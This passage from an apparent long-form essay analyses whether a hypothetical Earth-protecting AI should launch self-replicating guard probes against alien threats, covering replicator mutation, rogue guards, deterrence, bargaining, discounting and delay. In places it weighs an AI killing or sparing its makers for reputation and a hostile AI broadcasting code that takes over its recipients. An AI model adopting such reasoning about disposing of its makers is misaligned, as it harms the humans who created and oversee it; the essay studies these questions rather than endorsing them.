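
Carl Sagan and William Newman thought so. Their 1983 paper, *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, responded to Tipler's claim that the absence of self-replicating probes shows that nobody else exists. In a passage quoted by Felton, they warn that uncontrolled replicators would convert the entire universe into about 10⁴⁷ machines. They argue that any sensible civilization would therefore make sure that nobody built interstellar replicators.

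One machine would have to double 37 times to produce one for every star in the Milky Way, and 156 times to produce 10⁴⁷. So the danger comes from machines that keep replicating after they have done their job. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) points out that Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate of replication than Tipler did.

Tipler doubted that civilizations would show such restraint. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he rejected Sagan's suggestion that an advanced civilization could get everything it wanted from its own solar system, and said he expected such civilizations to explore with intelligent self-reproducing machines. He had already estimated in Physics Today that a slow probe, travelling at 30 km per second, would cost $3 billion to $30 billion. At that price, a single government could break a ban that everyone else obeyed. Forgan similarly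 objects to Sagan and Newman that civilizations are not unified, and that once technology is good enough, a very small number of people could launch a fleet.

A singleton could enforce a ban on self-replicating machines on its own world. But Sagan and Newman's policy also requires stopping other civilizations from building them, and the obvious way to do this throughout the Galaxy is to station machines at every star. That would take far more resources without self-replicating probes. Sagan and Newman's argument for restraint therefore becomes an argument for something very like defensive expansion. It also gives prudent aliens a reason to destroy the forest AI's guards on sight, since the guards would be replicators themselves and the aliens couldn't know they were harmless.

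### Why is the Earth still here?

Oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere has been a visible sign of life for about a billion years. If berserkers can cross the Milky Way in ten million years and attack living planets, any built in the Milky Way during nearly all of that time should have reached Earth by now. Life on Earth has continued without a break, so such berserkers probably don't exist in our galaxy.

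Felton says Brin suggested that berserkers could account for past mass extinctions. But the passage Felton quotes is about alien colonists who ruined the planets they had settled, and Brin ranks that idea near the bottom of his list of possibilities. A berserker attack that left enough animals alive to evolve into humans would also have been ineffective.

Only survivors can make this argument, as with other arguments from the Earth's survival, so other planets offer a fairer test. If astronomers find oxygen-rich atmospheres on many old planets nearby, nobody has been sterilizing living worlds in this part of the Galaxy. If they find none, berserkers are only one possible explanation, because the hard-steps model also predicts that such atmospheres are rare.

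Four versions of the hypothesis are compatible with a living Earth.

| Berserkers are | Why the Earth has survived | What we should expect | Would guards in other galaxies help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | They are here but inactive | Alien machines somewhere in the Solar System | No, because the danger is already inside |
| Triggered by technology | Plants and animals don't provoke them | An attack some time after the trigger | No, and launching the guards might be the trigger |
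| Recent | They haven't had time to arrive | A frontier now crossing the Milky Way | No, the AI would need guards near home |
| Distant | They started in another galaxy | No sign of them here until they arrive | Yes, if the guards get there first |

Searches so far provide some evidence against dormant machines. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, reports that nobody has found alien objects in the asteroid belt or on the Moon, which orbiting cameras have mapped at a resolution of half a metre, but that nobody has mapped the whole Solar System well enough to rule them out. For example, astronomers would need images with a resolution of 10 cm, five times as sharp as those of the Moon, to spot human-sized objects on the 10,000 or so asteroids of one promising type. However, he thinks a self-replicating machine would be too large to hide easily.

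Human radio signals have begun to test the triggered version. If a berserker d light years away hears a broadcast and leaves at once at speed v, it will arrive d × (1 + c/v) years after the broadcast. *I Love Lucy*, Brin's example, first aired 75 years ago. If berserkers travel at a tenth of the speed of light, any within 6.8 light years that heard the programme and left at once should have arrived by now. At almost the speed of light, this distance rises to about 37 light years. At the stellar density Ellery gives, there are about five stars within the shorter distance and 850 within the longer one. So far, the test rules out only nearby machines that would detect television signals and respond quickly. The forest AI could still face machines that wait for a Dyson swarm or a fleet of probes before responding.

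The recent version requires a coincidence. If a builder was equally likely to appear at any time in the past ten billion years, the chance that it appeared within the last ten million is one in a thousand. The distant version avoids this problem because most galaxies that could threaten the Earth are too far away for anything launched recently to have arrived. It is also the only one of the four versions that supports claiming other galaxies, and it requires the same of the AI as the grabby aliens model does.

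### When probes eat probes

If copying faults turn some probes into predators, the predators might keep probe numbers down and make berserkers less of a threat. Forgan tested this idea as an explanation for why nobody has seen any probes. He modelled a network of 500 stars in a ring between about 23,000 and 33,000 light years from the centre of the Galaxy. At each star, prey probes copied themselves from local material, and predators copied themselves only by consuming prey. Both kinds spread along the network's links to neighbouring stars.

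In the first run, the two populations rose and fell about every nine million years before settling. When probes rarely left their home stars, this took 200 to 400 million years, but the final totals were much the same. When prey grew faster at some stars than at others, the swings continued. Large numbers of prey survived in every run, so Forgan concluded that predators can't explain the silence.

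His result is less reassuring for an AI that wants to use the prey as guards. In the first run, each star had enough material for 20,000 prey. With the same settings, the equations for a single star predict that the populations would settle at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators. Astronomers would still have plenty of probes to find, but the AI would have 95% fewer guards than the star could support.

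Chen and colleagues think that even this is too optimistic. A mutant that learns to eat other probes probably won't forget how to use asteroids, so they let both kinds live on ordinary material. If x is the number of original probes and y the number of mutants, the populations change at the rates

dx/dt = (α − B)x − βxy

dy/dt = (A − γ)y + δxy + Bx

Here α is the rate at which the originals copy themselves, B the rate at which they mutate, and β the rate at which the mutants consume them. The mutants grow at rate A on ordinary material, gain δ from consuming originals, and break down at rate γ. The originals start to decline when the number of mutants, y, exceeds (α − B)/β. In Forgan's model, predators starve when prey become scarce, which lets the prey recover. Here the mutants can keep multiplying on ordinary material, so they eventually pass the threshold and the originals die out.

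The mutants spread about as fast as the originals would have, so for Chen and colleagues the puzzle of the missing probes remains. For the forest AI, the same result would mean that hostile machines had replaced its entire guard. But the model leaves out distance. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, points out that predators also have to stop and copy themselves, so they can't overtake probes that are already moving outwards. Guards at the frontier would therefore survive, but mutants could still reach the Earth, at the centre, by heading inwards.

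### Could the AI's guards turn on it?

Benford warned in a letter to Physics Today that cosmic rays would steadily alter the instructions of self-replicating machines, and that one might return and destroy the biosphere of the planet that launched it. He thought a wise society would keep its replicators within a few hundred parsecs (roughly 1,000 light years) of home.

New enemies could also come from undamaged settlements. Émile Torres argued in 2018 that colonizing space would make catastrophic conflict more likely, because colonies would develop into different species with different beliefs, would be too far apart for a central authority to police, and would have reason to fear each other. Torres was writing about humanity's descendants, whereas a singleton's copies would start with the same goal. But guards that have to learn from what they meet, without supervision, might understand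 that goal very differently after a few hundred million years.

More settlements also mean more chances to cause a disaster that nobody can defend against, such as vacuum decay. Ord points out that 100 billion settled star systems would run as much of this risk in one century as a single system would in 100 billion centuries, though he accepts that spreading out also protects against local disasters.

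In the example that compared hiding with expansion, guards lowered the risk from settlers by five percentage points, so launching them is a mistake if they are more than 5% likely to ruin the Earth themselves. If each of the 2 billion galaxies inside the return radius had one guard, and the forests would be destroyed if even one guard turned against the Earth, each guard's chance of turning could be no more than about one in 40 billion to keep the total risk within 5%.

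Other guards can fight a rogue guard, whereas they can't fight vacuum decay. Suppose each galaxy has thirteen guards that watch one another, and any seven can overpower the rest. If each has a 1% chance of turning rogue, independently of the others, the chance that seven or more do is about one in 60 billion. The group could therefore be far more reliable than any single guard, provided that the guards don't all fail for the same reason.

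### Does error correction solve the problem?

Carl Shulman (2012) argues on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, that harmful mutations should be far rarer in self-replicating machines than in living things, because computers can compare several copies of the same information and correct any differences. The Nadjs had objected that perfect copying would take infinite energy, but the AI doesn't need perfect copies.

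For example, suppose that a guard's program takes up an exabyte (8 × 10¹⁸ bits), and that each stored bit has a one in a million chance of being wrong. If the guard keeps several copies and uses the majority value for each bit, the chance of error falls sharply with each extra pair of copies. With nine copies, making two trillion guards would produce about 2,000 wrong bits across all of them. With eleven, the chance of even one wrong bit among all the guards would be less than 1%. The guards would have to repeat the comparison regularly during their journeys to correct errors before too many built up.

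Shulman also doubts that competition would favour probes without such instructions. He compares two civilizations, one that only wants to spread and one that wants to spread first and then create happy lives. The second has to give its probes extra instructions, but these might take up only a billionth of their memory and slow them down by a trillionth. After the first civilization's probes had travelled 10 billion light years, the second's would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Instructions to protect the Earth would burden the probes just as little. In the comments, Hanson agreed that patient colonists could compete, but said it would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Another reader objected that the argument assumes the probes' goals never mutate and that they can defend what they have claimed.

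A built-in limit on copying could provide further protection. The editorial *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022) describes Ellery's proposal for a counter that would track how many times a line of machines had copied itself and wreck its memory at a set limit. The proposal is modeled on the way human cells stop dividing after a certain number of generations. The editorial adds that preventing runaway replication would take several layers of protection, and cancer shows that cells can get round their own limit. Chen and colleagues warn against a different safeguard, a kill code that shuts down any probe that no longer recognizes its relatives. They worry that linking recognition to shutdown would let one mutation damage both. But they want the number of probes to keep growing, whereas the forest AI would usually rather lose a guard than have it turn disloyal.

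None of these safeguards deals with a mistake in the original design. If the AI has described its goal badly, error correction will preserve the bad description for billions of years. Error correction also makes the guards more alike, so a situation that causes one to turn against the AI may cause all thirteen to do so, and the majority will then protect those that have turned. Giving the guards different designs would make them less likely to fail together but more likely to disagree.

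Even if error correction preserves every bit of a guard's orders, a guard clever enough to deal with an unfamiliar enemy may also reinterpret them. Shulman suggests that probes could carry an instruction to obey later messages from behind the frontier. But a correction would reach a guard 100 million light years away at least 200 million years after it went wrong, and an enemy who learned to forge such messages could take over the whole fleet.

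The AI could reduce the danger by launching every guard from home and giving them no designs for interstellar craft. A Dyson swarm could send guards to all the useful galaxies with about half a day's output, so the AI wouldn't need long chains of probes that build more probes. A guard that turned against the AI would then have to reinvent interstellar travel before it could threaten the Earth. But a loyal guard would also have to reinvent it before it could pursue an intruder to another star or replace a garrison in the next galaxy.

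## Could deterrence, bargaining or trade replace expansion?

The AI wouldn't have to rely on distant guards if it could give aliens a reason to leave the Earth alone. It could threaten to inflict losses on any attacker, offer a deal, or make itself more useful to the aliens intact than destroyed. Any of these would take far less space than guarding a sphere of galaxies.

### Threatening revenge

In *MAD with aliens?*, Janne Korhonen (2013) compares a civilization considering a first strike with the United States in the early Cold War. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. In 1954, a study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to start a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough nuclear weapons to threaten America. No such war followed, and Korhonen considers fear of retaliation a major reason.

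Retaliation between stars wouldn't take much hardware. By Korhonen's figures, a one-tonne probe travelling at half the speed of light carries about half as much energy as all the nuclear weapons on Earth. The AI could scatter launchers through the outer Solar System, where an attacker would struggle to find them all. Because the weapons would take decades or centuries to arrive, the AI wouldn't need to keep them on alert, which makes accidental war less likely.

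Even if an attacker is 90% sure of meeting each of Korhonen's four conditions for escaping punishment, from finding the right targets to provoking nobody else, it still has a 34% chance of being punished. An attack that killed almost everyone might not protect the attacker for long either. Korhonen estimates that 5,000 survivors whose numbers grew by 1% a year would reach seven billion in little more than 700 years. The correct figure at that rate is about 1,400 years, which is still very little time for an attacker that wants permanent safety.

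To estimate how much punishment would deter an attack, Korhonen starts from an assumption in nuclear planning that the ability to hit any ten cities would deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities contain about 8% of the population, so Korhonen suggests that a threat to 1–10% of everything the attacker has might be enough. A 34% chance of losing a planet is far above this threshold for a species that lives on only one. For an empire of 1,000 equally valuable planets, the same chance of losing one is an average loss of 0.034%, about a thirtieth of the 1% minimum.

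Korhonen replies that a civilization too strong to fear retaliation would have no security reason to attack and could find resources more easily elsewhere. Korhonen also doubts that any civilization in our galaxy strips every star system in its path, since we see no sign of one. But settlers could want the AI's star even if they didn't fear the AI, and the grabby aliens model explains why we might not have seen them yet. The threat of revenge is therefore a better deterrent against civilizations that attack out of fear, as in the dark forest hypothesis, than against large expanding ones.

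An AI that could trigger vacuum decay could threaten an empire of a million galaxies even if it held only a tiny region of space. But everyone within range would have a reason to destroy the AI before it could act.

The forest AI also has trouble making its threat believable. Once the forests are gone, revenge does nothing for its goal, so an attacker who understands the goal may expect it not to retaliate. The AI could build launchers that retaliate automatically, or keep seeds and machines elsewhere so that it still has something to protect. Wiblin recommends an invisible force for striking back, but to deter an attack, the AI would have to tell others that the launchers exist while hiding where they are.

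Deterrence is weakest when the AI is new, if Millidge is right that young, unprepared civilizations are much easier to destroy. Even then, an attacker might hold back for fear of a trap. Korhonen suggests that an advanced civilization could imitate a primitive one to lure aggressors into the open. With the example payoffs used for Naudé's games, attacking weak-looking planets stops being worthwhile once more than one in 11 is a deadly lure.

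### Burning the prize

Against settlers, the AI might do better to threaten to destroy its own resources so that an invader would gain nothing. Sandberg relies on this scorched-earth threat when he assumes that nobody will take space that someone else has claimed.

Suppose a star system is worth 100 units to an invader, who must spend 20 to seize it. If the defender can destroy 90 units of that value first, the invader collects only 10, for a net loss of 10. The table shows how the result depends on the details.

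| Situation | Invader collects | Invader spends | Invader's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defender burns nothing | 100 | 20 | +80 |
| The defender burns 90 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| The defender burns 90, but invading is cheap | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| The burning fails half the time | 55 on average | 20 | +35 |
| The defender burns 90, but the invader values its removal at 30 | 10, plus 30 for the removal | 20 | +20 |

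The threat works only if invading would use more resources than the defender would leave unburned. In the basic example, the burning has to succeed at least 89% of the time. The last row shows the exception Sandberg allows for, an invader with goals other than resources. An invader that only wants the defender gone may even benefit if the defender burns the system.

Destroying a star system would also be very difficult. Sandberg assumes that advanced civilizations can freely convert matter into energy, whereas the Sun will convert less than a thousandth of its mass in its lifetime. A guard that has just landed in a distant galaxy with a few kilograms of equipment can't destroy anything important, so this threat won't protect the galaxy until the guard has built a large industry there.

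The defender might not go through with the burning, because the invader, once it has arrived, could offer to leave the defender 15 units if it burns nothing. The invader would then gain 65, and the defender would keep 15 instead of losing everything. The forest AI could propose a similar deal. Burning the forests would destroy what it wants to protect, but it could threaten to wreck as much of the rest of the Solar System as possible, and offer to hand it over intact if the invader spares the Earth.

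### Why would anyone fight?

War wastes some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should be a peaceful division that both prefer. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) imagines two people dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both would be better off with any split that gives each more than $30.

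In general, if p is the first side's chance of winning, and c₁ and c₂ are what the two sides would lose by fighting, as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace when the first side's share is between

p − c₁ and p + c₂

The forest AI should be easy to satisfy. The Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass and receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. A settler that wanted material and energy could take almost everything else in the Solar System and lose very little by leaving the Earth alone. Even if the AI had no chance of winning, the settler would be better off giving up anything worth less than c₂ than fighting for it. But this assumes that the AI would fight if it got nothing.

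Fearon says one reason rational opponents can miss such a bargain is that each side has private information and a motive to exaggerate its strength. If both are certain they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of the $100 can satisfy both. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan knew that its forces were stronger than the Russians believed. The Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have ruined the plan. An AI with hidden launchers would have the same problem.

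Another reason is that power shifts. Suppose an established civilization would beat the AI nine times out of ten today, but their chances will be equal in a million years. In the $100 example, fighting now is worth $70 to the established civilization. If it waits, the AI could eventually push the established civilization's share down to little more than $30. The AI might promise never to do so, but nobody could make it keep the promise. If most of the prize's value lies in the period after the shift, the established civilization does better to fight now. Fearon emphasises that the declining side can have this motive even if it doesn't fear a later attack, because it wants to avoid the peace terms it would then have to accept.

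A large advantage from striking first can also prevent a deal. If a surprise attack raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, each side expects $60 from attacking first, and no deal can give both that much.

Light lag makes these problems worse. A rival in Andromeda would wait five million years for a reply to an offer, and the side that was weaker when negotiations began could be stronger by the time they ended.

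Fearon is less convinced that wars happen because some prizes can't be shared, since the sides can usually compensate each other. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argues that the problem in such cases is the difficulty of making binding promises. If well-meaning aliens wanted to change the Earth's climate, the AI could offer them another planet to improve, even though the Earth might look like a prize that can't be shared.

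Giving up territory can be dangerous even for an AI with no use for it, because the new owner may use it to demand more. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would do this. If the AI let settlers have the rest of the Solar System, they could build a Dyson swarm beside the forests, then threaten to burn them unless the AI surrendered its remaining defences. Agreeing would not immediately harm anything the AI valued, but it would leave the AI unable to resist the next demand.

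Fearon mentions that the growing side might solve the problem of shifting power by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. This should suit the forest AI, which doesn't value growth for its own sake. It could dismantle its probe factories, for example, but it would still have to convince a stranger that it had no others.

### Could the AIs inspect each other?

Advanced AIs may have ways of building trust that states lack. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds for honesty, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or jointly oversee the building of a third AI that both sides trust to represent them.

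Yudkowsky and Soares are discussing AIs on Earth, but the same methods could address Fearon's problems when they arise between civilizations. Inspection would reveal private information, and a jointly built successor could enforce promises. For example, two expanding civilizations might give such a successor control of all the weapons near their border.

The weaker side could trust the successor only as far as it could check the design. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans could tell a fair proposal for a new AI from one designed to cheat them. An AI dealing with a civilization a hundred million years older might have the same problem. Even a fair successor couldn't control a fleet that one side had kept secret.

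Letting a stranger inspect its mind is also dangerous for the AI. *Believable Promises*, an essay on trust between AIs, compares rivals to construction companies submitting sealed bids. A company that knows its competitor's bid can offer to do the work for a dollar less, so competing AIs won't want to reveal too much about their code and values. In Fearon's example, a stranger who learned that the AI would accept anything over $30 could offer $31 and keep $69, a bad deal for the AI but still better than war. If the AI revealed the positions of its launchers, or a flaw in its reasoning, it could lose the Earth. The stranger might also show the AI a harmless mind while a different one controlled its ships.

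To inspect a mind from a distance, the AI would have to receive a copy and probably run parts of it. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* describes how a hostile AI could broadcast code that would reproduce it and take over any civilization that ran the code. The paper proposes warning aliens never to run such messages or build anything based on them. Two AIs that followed this advice could study each other's code but not safely test how it behaved.

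*Believable Promises* also describes how people could make an AI's promises more credible by recording its creation. They would film the AI being started from published code at several sites, allow random inspections, and spread copies or checksums (short codes that reveal changes to a file) so widely that even a very capable AI would struggle to alter them all. Aliens would have little reason to trust recordings that the AI could have spent a million years forging. A broadcast would be better evidence, because nobody can alter a radio signal after it has left. If people broadcast the checksums when they started the AI, aliens who received them could later confirm that the recordings dated from that time, but not that the AI was still running the same code.

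### What could they trade?

Trade might give neighbours a reason to protect the AI even if they didn't trust it. Korhonen appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The stronger party can concentrate on what it does best and trade for everything else.

Moving bulk goods between stars would usually use more resources than making them at home. Information is much easier to send, so the AI could trade designs, scientific results, warnings about other civilizations or records of life on Earth. In return, a neighbour could send information or provide a service in its own territory, such as stopping hostile probes on their way to the Solar System.

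Selling a complete record of the forests would be a mistake, because a customer with a perfect copy might no longer care what happened to the original. The AI would be safer if the customer valued a continuing supply of new information, such as observations of species as they evolve. It should also avoid selling technology that would make a neighbour better at war.

Without a court to enforce contracts, the parties could trade in small instalments and stop if the other side cheated. Civilizations 100 light years apart could make 5,000 exchanges in a million years, so each would risk only a tiny part of the total at a time. At 230 million light years, Olson's estimate allows only about 70 exchanges before the expansion of the universe ends communication. If the exchanges were equal, a cheat could steal about 1.4% of the total, and nobody could punish cheating in the final exchange.

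Comparative advantage shows that trade can be better than no contact, but not that it is better than conquest. Suppose that trade with the AI is worth 1 unit to a neighbour and that the Solar System is worth 50. Without trade, the neighbour has a reason to invade if the invasion would use fewer than 50 units. Trade lowers that threshold only to 49, so the AI would still need almost the same defences.

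### Norms and reputation

Shared rules might protect the AI from neighbours that could profit from conquest. Bostrom calls the beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale the "cosmic host" and suggests several ways they might develop common norms. Civilizations could come to want similar things as they take advice from AI and redesign themselves. Those in contact could develop rules by dealing with one another. Others might coordinate without meeting, by predicting one another's choices. Even enemies might support a norm that ended their conflict, as two countries at war might both welcome an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

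Bostrom thinks the host might welcome a cooperative superintelligence as a trading partner, and that an AI whose goals need few resources might be more acceptable. The forest AI could fit this description if it didn't expand. But it is unclear whether the norms would reward restraint. Bostrom lists several ways to weight civilizations' preferences, such as one vote per civilization, one vote per unit of energy, or more votes for the powerful. Expanding would give the AI more influence if votes were allocated by energy, but not if each civilization had one vote.

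Beings that can never reach the Earth would also have little influence over this AI. Bostrom suggests that they could affect places outside their control by making what happens in their own territory depend on how others behave. This would influence only agents that care what happens in that territory, and the forest AI cares only about the Earth. It would have to consider only beings that might come here, and perhaps anyone running our world as a simulation, which Bostrom considers a real possibility.

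Some writers have proposed that an AI might spare the species that made it in order to look trustworthy to civilizations it meets later. Killing its makers would be irreversible, and aliens might conclude that the AI would be equally ruthless towards them. Some aliens might also have AIs that were loyal to their own makers and wanted to punish it for the killing. If its makers were still alive, the AI could show them as evidence of its restraint without letting aliens inspect its mind.

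The survival of an AI's makers would be only weak evidence that it was trustworthy, however. Keeping them alive would take a very small share of a powerful AI's resources, so a ruthless AI that expected observers might do it too. Suppose that every trustworthy AI spares its makers and so do 90% of ruthless ones. Observers who thought an AI equally likely to be either would raise the chance that it was trustworthy only from 50% to 53% if it had spared its makers. If it had killed them, the observers would know it was ruthless. Sparing its makers would therefore mainly help an AI avoid a terrible reputation.

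Observers would also have to be able to check that the AI's makers were flourishing. From far away, they might not be able to tell flourishing makers from captives or a forgery. If the evidence were easy to forge, the AI could kill its makers and fake their survival.

Aliens might not care what happens to the AI's makers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting humanity's, just as people don't consider a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn. The AI might also consider its makers dangerous if they could build a rival to it.

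### When is a small holding enough?

The main difficulty with relying on a deal is that the stronger side tends to get a larger share. If the AI raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, the range of peaceful outcomes in Fearon's example moves from $30–70 to $50–90, so it can expect a larger share without fighting. An AI that hopes to negotiate therefore has a reason to claim more space first, even if it has no other use for it. But its neighbours have the same reason, and if both sides double their strength, the odds stay the same and both have wasted their effort.

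Rational opponents might also fight because peace is expensive to maintain, according to Branislav Slantchev's lecture notes *Causes of War* (2005). Suppose each side has to spend $25 on forces to protect a $50 share. Peace is then worth only $25 to each, whereas fighting is worth $30 if the winner can disarm afterwards.

The forest AI needs only a deal that includes the Earth, not the largest possible share, so it is under less pressure to compete. More territory would do little to deter a rival that wants only resources, because the rival would also have more to gain by attacking. The AI could instead make itself a less attractive target by giving up everything it doesn't need for defence.

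A small holding could therefore be enough against rivals that want resources, provided that a surprise attack can't disable its defences and rivals don't expect the AI to become a threat. The first settlers might be small probes that could reach another star within decades, so even modest defences around the Sun might persuade them to go elsewhere. If they later filled the rest of the Galaxy, they would be far stronger than the AI, and nothing would force them to keep their promises. But they would already have about 100 billion stars, so one more would hardly be worth the resources a war would consume.

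The AI couldn't count on this if the settlers wanted living planets, considered any independent power a future danger, or hated the AI. Wiblin points out a civilization that objects to something specific might get what it wants more easily by negotiating than by fighting. If it objects to the AI's existence, though, the AI has nothing to offer and would be safer with guards far enough away to keep such a civilization out of range.

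## How should a small chance of a distant threat affect what an AI does now?

If a hostile civilization can't be bought off, guards may be the only protection left. But the AI would have to accept the risks of launching them now, to prevent an attack that may never come. Expanding is better than doing nothing only if

p × r > c + q

As before, p is the chance that a hostile expander reaches home while the goal still matters, and r is the share of that danger that expansion removes. c is what the AI gives up to expand, as a fraction of what it would lose if it lost the Earth, and q is the chance that expansion itself causes the AI to lose the Earth. In the earlier version of this rule, r also accounted for the harm expansion could do, which q now covers.

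Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that aliens will reach the Earth, and that one in ten arrivals would destroy the forests, so p is 0.01. If guards would stop a tenth of these attacks, r is 0.1 and p × r is 0.001. Launching the guards would take about half a day of the Sun's output, which is less than a trillionth of what the Sun will produce over the next five billion years. Even if c were as high as a billionth, it would be only a millionth of p × r, so it would hardly affect the decision.

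Expansion is therefore worthwhile only if q, the chance that it ruins the Earth, either by provoking an attack or through guards that turn on their owner, is below one in a thousand.

Multiplying the average p by the average r can be misleading, because both depend on how crowded the universe is. In a crowded universe, the threat is serious, but rivals will have claimed most galaxies before the guards arrive. In an empty universe, the guards could hold every galaxy, but there would be no threat. Suppose these cases are equally likely, with p at 0.02 and r at zero in the crowded universe, and p at zero and r at 0.2 in the empty one. The averages are still 0.01 and 0.1, but expansion protects nothing in either case, and the guards could turn on the Earth in both.

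The AI could also expand only part of the way. Suppose that guards in the nearest 1,000 galaxies would provide half the protection, and that each guard has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruining the Earth. Guarding all 2 billion galaxies inside the return radius would create twice as much risk as it removed, while guarding only the nearest 1,000 would remove 500,000 times as much risk as it created.

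### Losses a billion years away

An AI might care less about a loss the later it comes. If it discounts the future at a yearly rate δ, a loss t years away keeps e^(−δt) of its weight. At a rate of 10⁻⁸, or 1% per million years, a loss a billion years away keeps about 0.00005 of its weight. A rate of 1% a year, ordinary for a human investor, has the same effect in 1,000 years.

In the example, discounting at 10⁻⁸ a year reduces the benefit of expansion from one in a thousand to about one in 22 million, which is still 45 times the billionth that the AI gives up to launch. But if the launch provoked a neighbour into attacking 100,000 years from now, the loss from that attack would keep 99.9% of its weight. The AI could then accept only about a one in 22 million chance of provoking it.

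A patient AI could have a similar reason to give later attacks less weight. If something else has a 10⁻⁸ chance of destroying the forests each year, they will probably be gone before an attack that comes in a billion years. But uncertainty about this rate makes a large difference. If the AI thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 10⁻⁸ or zero, it would give the forests about a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, and the attack about half the weight it would have if the forests were certain to last.

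If the AI wants as many years of forest as possible, the timing of a loss matters even if the AI doesn't discount the future. Suppose it could keep the forests alive for five billion years. It would lose a fifth of that total if an attack destroyed them after four billion years, but nearly all of it if a rogue guard destroyed them in the next century.

In a footnote to his argument for unlimited expansion, Bostrom asks whether an agent that discounts the future would eventually stop sending probes. He says it would not. The present value of resources obtained in the far future shrinks towards zero, but so does the present cost of obtaining them. If the agent launches a probe at time s, pays K for it and receives a gain G after a further m years, the launch is worth

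e^(−δs) × (G × e^(−δm) − K)

Bostrom is right that the launch date can't turn a good investment into a bad one, because it affects only the factor outside the brackets. But he adds that the gain and the cost shrink equally only up to a constant factor, and for defence this factor, e^(−δm), may determine whether the investment is worthwhile. If a probe harvests a nearby star within a century, the factor is 0.999999 at a discount rate of 10⁻⁸. If a guard prevents an attack a billion years after its launch, the factor is 0.00005. With a gain of 0.001 and a cost of a billionth, the AI would refuse to launch the guard at any discount rate above about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, even though it might keep harvesting stars indefinitely.

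### Goals with an end date

An AI whose goal ends has no reason to guard against threats that would arrive afterwards. The table gives rough estimates for an AI that stays at home, based on Hanson and colleagues' two detailed examples of their grabby aliens model. In the second example, one civilization in a hundred meets another within 6 million years, and in the first this takes about three times as long. The estimates in the first two rows assume that the chance of an arrival grows in proportion to time over the short periods they cover.

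| The goal ends after | Chance of an arrival first (power 6, half the speed of light) | Chance of an arrival first (power 12, three quarters of the speed of light) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 1 million years | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 100 million years | 3% | 8% |
| 1 billion years | 25% | about 50% |

These figures assume the model is correct, and they include friendly arrivals. If one arrival in ten is destructive and guards stop a tenth of those, expanding gives an AI with a million-year goal at most about an eight-in-a-million chance of stopping a destructive arrival. Even this is probably too high, because guards could meet the aliens no more than half a million light years from home.

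### Expanding and expanding now

An AI with a good reason to expand may still have no reason to hurry. Suppose that aliens set out from a distance D at speed v, and the AI sets out d years later at the same speed. Their frontiers meet at the time t when

v × t + v × (t − d) = D

By then the AI has covered a distance of D/2 − vd/2. The delay has moved the border vd/2 closer to home, however far away the aliens started. Waiting 1,000 years therefore moves the border at most 500 light years closer, even if both sides travel at almost the speed of light.

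If the border would otherwise have been 200 million light years away in every direction, the AI loses less than 0.001% of its territory. At the density implied by Ord's estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies, that territory would have contained about 36,000 galaxies. The AI's expected loss is a quarter of a galaxy, so it would probably lose nothing, with a small chance of losing a galaxy or two that both sides would have reached at nearly the same time.

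The formula assumes the AI and the aliens travel at the same speed. If the aliens travel at a different speed w, the border moves by vwd/(v + w), which is still never more than half a light year for each year of delay. The formula also assumes the aliens don't change their plans when they see the AI coming.

A third simplification is that space isn't expanding. For short delays this makes little difference if distances refer to where galaxies are today and the frontiers eventually meet. In directions where the AI would meet nobody, the expansion of the universe limits how far it can go, and each year of delay reduces that distance by up to a full light year instead of half. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) puts the loss at about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies a year, and rejects the idea that it calls for "a grand strategy of haste". His figure fits a sphere with a radius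 of 16.5 billion light years that shrinks by one light year a year, since the volume falls three times as fast, in proportion, as the radius.

Waiting could even increase the AI's territory if it used the time to develop faster probes. Suppose the aliens start 400 million light years away and both sides travel at 80% of the speed of light. If the AI could raise its probes' speed to 81%, it could spend about 3 million years on research and still claim as much space as if it had left at once.

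### What the AI could learn by waiting

The AI could best use the time to find out how dangerous the guards are. Suppose p × r is 0.001, and the AI thinks q is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01. The average q is about 0.005, which is greater than p × r, so launching now would be a mistake. If 1,000 years of tests would reveal the true value of q, the AI could wait and launch only if it was 0.0001. This plan is worth 0.00045 on average. The territory lost by waiting would reduce that by only a few billionths, assuming that protection is proportional to the volume held.

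Bostrom describes the standard way to value information, which is to compare how well an agent can expect to do with and without it. Information that couldn't change any decision is worth nothing. A study of whether a launch would take six hours or twelve would be useless to this AI, but tests of its guards' loyalty could change its decision.

Some tests would take much longer than 1,000 years. The AI could let machines copy themselves for thousands of generations in the Solar System and look for faults, but this wouldn't show how a guard's understanding of its orders might change if it were alone for 100 million years. Even by waiting a million years, the AI would lose less than 1% of the territory. In the example, it loses about 7.5 trillionths of what the forests are worth to it with each further year of waiting, so another year of tests is worthwhile if the AI expects it to reduce q by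 more than that.

### Reasons to hurry

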